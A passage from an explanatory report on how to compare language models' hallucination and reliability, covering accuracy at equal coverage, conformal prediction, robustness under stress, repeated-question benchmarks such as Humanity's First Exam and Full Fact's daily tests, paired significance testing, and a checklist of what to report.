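A model also lowers its own coverage when it declines to answer. In the HalluLens test on Wikipedia facts, Llama 3.1 405B answered 43% of the questions and got 73% of those right, while GPT-4o answered 96%. A comparison at equal coverage would keep only the 43% of questions on which GPT-4o had the lowest entropy and check whether it got more than 73% of them right.

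Researchers should choose coverage levels before seeing the results. They also need a rule for ties, because semantic entropy from a few samples is often exactly zero. If 70 of 100 answers have zero entropy, reaching 50% coverage requires choosing 50 of those 70 at random or by a second score.

### Ranking by accuracy and uncertainty together

Conformal prediction is an older way to compare models' uncertainty on multiple-choice questions using a common scale. It turns a model's probabilities into a set of options that contains the right answer with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. Researchers use questions with known answers to set a probability threshold, and every option that meets the threshold enters the set. They can then rank models by accuracy and by average set size, where a smaller set means less uncertainty. Bhawesh Kumar and colleagues applied the method to multiple-choice questions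 in 2023, in work that *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint* cites.

Suppose every question has four options. Model K assigns 97% probability to one option and 1% to each of the others, and its most probable option is right 85% of the time. Model L assigns probabilities of 60%, 30%, 5% and 5%. Its most probable option is right 80% of the time, and its second most probable is right the other 20%.

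| | Model K | Model L |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 80% |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| Options in a 90% set | 4 | 2 |

To contain the right answer 90% of the time, K's sets must include options with a probability of 1%, which means all four options. L's sets need only its top two. Raw entropy makes K look far more certain, but L's probabilities narrow the answer down better. Unlike entropy, set size depends on the answer key, so it reflects K's confident errors.

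The method needs a fixed list of options, the probability of each, and new questions that resemble the ones used for calibration, so it is hard to apply to free-text answers or to commercial models that no longer return probabilities.

### Robustness as a change

None of these measures shows how a model behaves under pressure. Kumar and Mishra found that robustness research has no standard definition of robustness and no unified metric. They formally describe robustness as the degree to which a model's output stays "stable or correct" when the input changes. Output can be stable without being correct, as with model B, whose replies are very stable and always wrong.

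For errors, the simplest measure is

change = error rate under stress − error rate on the plain version

The stress can be a false detail, a user's objection or any of the other pressure tests, and each kind needs its own figure. Models can rank differently when compared by a ratio or by the share of right answers lost than when compared by the difference in points. The last row of this table assumes that no wrong answer became right under stress.

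| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, plain | 5% | 40% |
| Error rate, stress | 15% | 55% |
| Change | 10 points | 15 points |
| Ratio | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Right answers lost | 11% | 25% |

H looks more robust by the ratio and G by the other two measures. The ratio is unstable when the plain rate is very low, because one or two extra errors can double the ratio. The difference in points can mislead when the plain rate is very high, because the model has little room to get worse. Model B, at 100%, would show no change under any stress. Publishing the plain rate next to the change keeps readers from mistaking this for success.

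A large change can also come from a plain score inflated by leaked questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that changing the surface form of MMLU questions lowered accuracy by an average of 7.0 percentage points across six models, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. It estimated that 13.8% of MMLU's questions had leaked into training data, and attributed part of the fall to models recognising familiar wording. A model that had never seen the questions might have a smaller change simply because its plain score was lower. However, the paper ranks science and mathematics as the most contaminated subjects, so leaks may not explain the large falls in law and ethics.

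Entropy can be useful for comparing one model's answers with and without a false detail in the prompt. If the detail raises the error rate by 20 points and semantic entropy rises too, an entropy filter may catch some of the new errors. If entropy stays the same, many of the new errors are probably confident. The tokenizer and training are the same in both cases, so the direction of the change is meaningful even though its size in nats is not comparable between models.

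The other part of robustness is consistency across repeated and reworded questions. The share of questions on which every reply is acceptable measures this better than how often a model's replies agree. Models A and B have the same rate of agreement, but all replies are acceptable on 90% of questions for A and 0% for B.

Rewording a prompt can reveal inconsistencies that repeating it misses. ReliabilityBench, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024, covers simple arithmetic, word puzzles, geography, science and transforming information. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes a version with 401 questions in 27 wordings each, or 10,827 prompts. The benchmark also includes data on how difficult people found the questions, so researchers can check whether the questions a model gets wrong are the ones people would expect to be hard.

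### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released a benchmark on 24 November 2026 that combines repeats with variations. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 easy prompts, some with images, which form families of four closely related tasks. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The benchmark has four main measures:

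- **pass@1** is the share of single attempts that are right.
- **pass@4** is the share of prompts that the model gets right at least once in four attempts.
- **pass⁴** is the share that it gets right in all four.
- **Family pass⁴** requires every attempt at every prompt in the family to be right, which means 16 correct replies.

The top five of the 18 models had a pass@1 of 96% to 98%. Their family pass⁴ averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which measures whether a model can solve a family at all. Across all 18 models, the gap between family pass@4 and family pass⁴ ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

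If every reply had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the families. The top models did much better than that, so their errors must cluster in certain prompts or families. These models are completely reliable on most families, and a few families account for most of their failures.

*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The article adds that the best model still fails about one in thirteen easy questions. That figure counts families of questions, and a model fails a family if even one of its 16 replies is wrong. The share of wrong replies is much lower.

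DeepMind's choice of prompts makes failures look more common than they are on ordinary easy questions. Each family of prompts grew from a seed prompt, which qualified only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to find a failure absurd for such a capable model. Two of the five models were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and all were older than the current leaders. This selection tends to count against models related to those five, so it could have helped OpenAI's models, since only one of the five was from OpenAI.

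Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with errors involving text and symbols. Miscounting mugs is a different failure from inventing a disease, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model hallucinates least when asked about obscure or invented things.

The scoring method suits hallucination-inducing questions well, though. Suppose two models are asked about invented names, with four wordings and four attempts per name, and each abstains in 97% of its replies. The first always abstains on 97% of the names and always invents something about the rest. The second has a 3% chance of inventing something in any reply. Both hallucinate in 3% of replies, but all 16 replies are good for 97% of the names with the first model and only 61% with the second. Repeated sampling would reveal the second model's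 inventions but not the first's.

### Full Fact's daily questions

Most consistency tests repeat their questions within a short time. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, fact checkers and data scientists asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People then graded the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

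Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented outdated figures as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a few cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

A daily test can detect changes that sampling ten answers in one minute would miss, such as an update to the model or a change in the web pages it finds. But inconsistency across days is harder to interpret, because the correct answer can also change. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways, yet if the government changes a rule in week five, a good chatbot has to change its answer. Graders therefore need a dated answer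 key to separate justified changes from arbitrary ones.

Asking 22 questions on 70 days produces 1,540 replies per chatbot, but they carry much less information than replies to 1,540 different questions. If ρ is the correlation between the grades of two replies to the same question, k repeats of n questions are worth about

nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent replies. With ρ at 0.5, Full Fact's 1,540 replies are worth about 43. More days would give a better picture of how these 22 answers vary, but only more questions could show how the chatbots handle civic information in general.

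### Sampling error and paired comparisons

A hallucination rate of 30% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/1,000), or 1.45 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about ±2.8 points. If a second model hallucinates on 27% of a separate set of 1,000 questions, the difference is 3 points with a margin of ±4.0 points, so it could easily be chance.

Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because a hard question then counts against both. Let b be the number of questions on which only the first model hallucinates, and c the number on which only the second does. With n questions in total, the difference is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

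√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose both models hallucinate on the same 220 questions, only the first hallucinates on another 80, and only the second on another 50. The rates are still 30% and 27%, but the margin of error on the difference is now ±2.2 points. The confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 5.2 points, which excludes zero.

The same formula gives the margin for one model's change under stress, where b is the number of questions it fails only under stress and c is the number it fails only in the plain version. To compare two models' changes, researchers can subtract one model's change on each question from the other's, then find the average and standard error of these differences.

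Rojas (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google DeepMind estimated its confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing whole families of prompts at random, because the prompts in a family resemble each other. With 136 families, the margin on a score of 92.4% is roughly ±4.5 points. The 12-point gap between the first and fifth models is too large to be chance, but a gap of two or three points between models ranked next to each other could be. Researchers with ten samples per question should likewise draw whole questions, keeping each question's samples together.

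Comparing many models also produces some significant differences by chance. Eighteen models make 153 pairs, so even if all the models were equally good, about eight pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. Even a model that hallucinates on none of 100 questions could have a true hallucination rate as high as about 3%.

### What to report

These figures and settings let a reader compare two models and check the comparison.

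| Report | Details |
|---|---|
| Test conditions | Model version, date, temperature, reasoning setting, web search, length limit, number of samples |
| Hallucination rate | The denominator, with abstentions and unfinished replies counted separately |
| Control questions | Accuracy and refusal rate on matched questions with known answers |
| Stable inventions | Share of questions on which the model gives the same false answer every time |
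| Entropy | Type, unit, grouping method and rule for abstentions; no ranking of models by its average |
| AUROC | One figure per model and type of question, with the number of wrong answers |
| Accuracy at equal coverage | Two or three levels chosen in advance, with the rule for ties |
| Change under stress | Plain rate, stressed rate and difference for each kind of stress |
| Consistency | Share of questions with acceptable replies in every wording and repeat |
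| Judge model | Error rates on a sample that people have graded, for each model under test |
| Uncertainty of the comparison | Paired differences on the same questions, with 95% intervals that keep related questions together |
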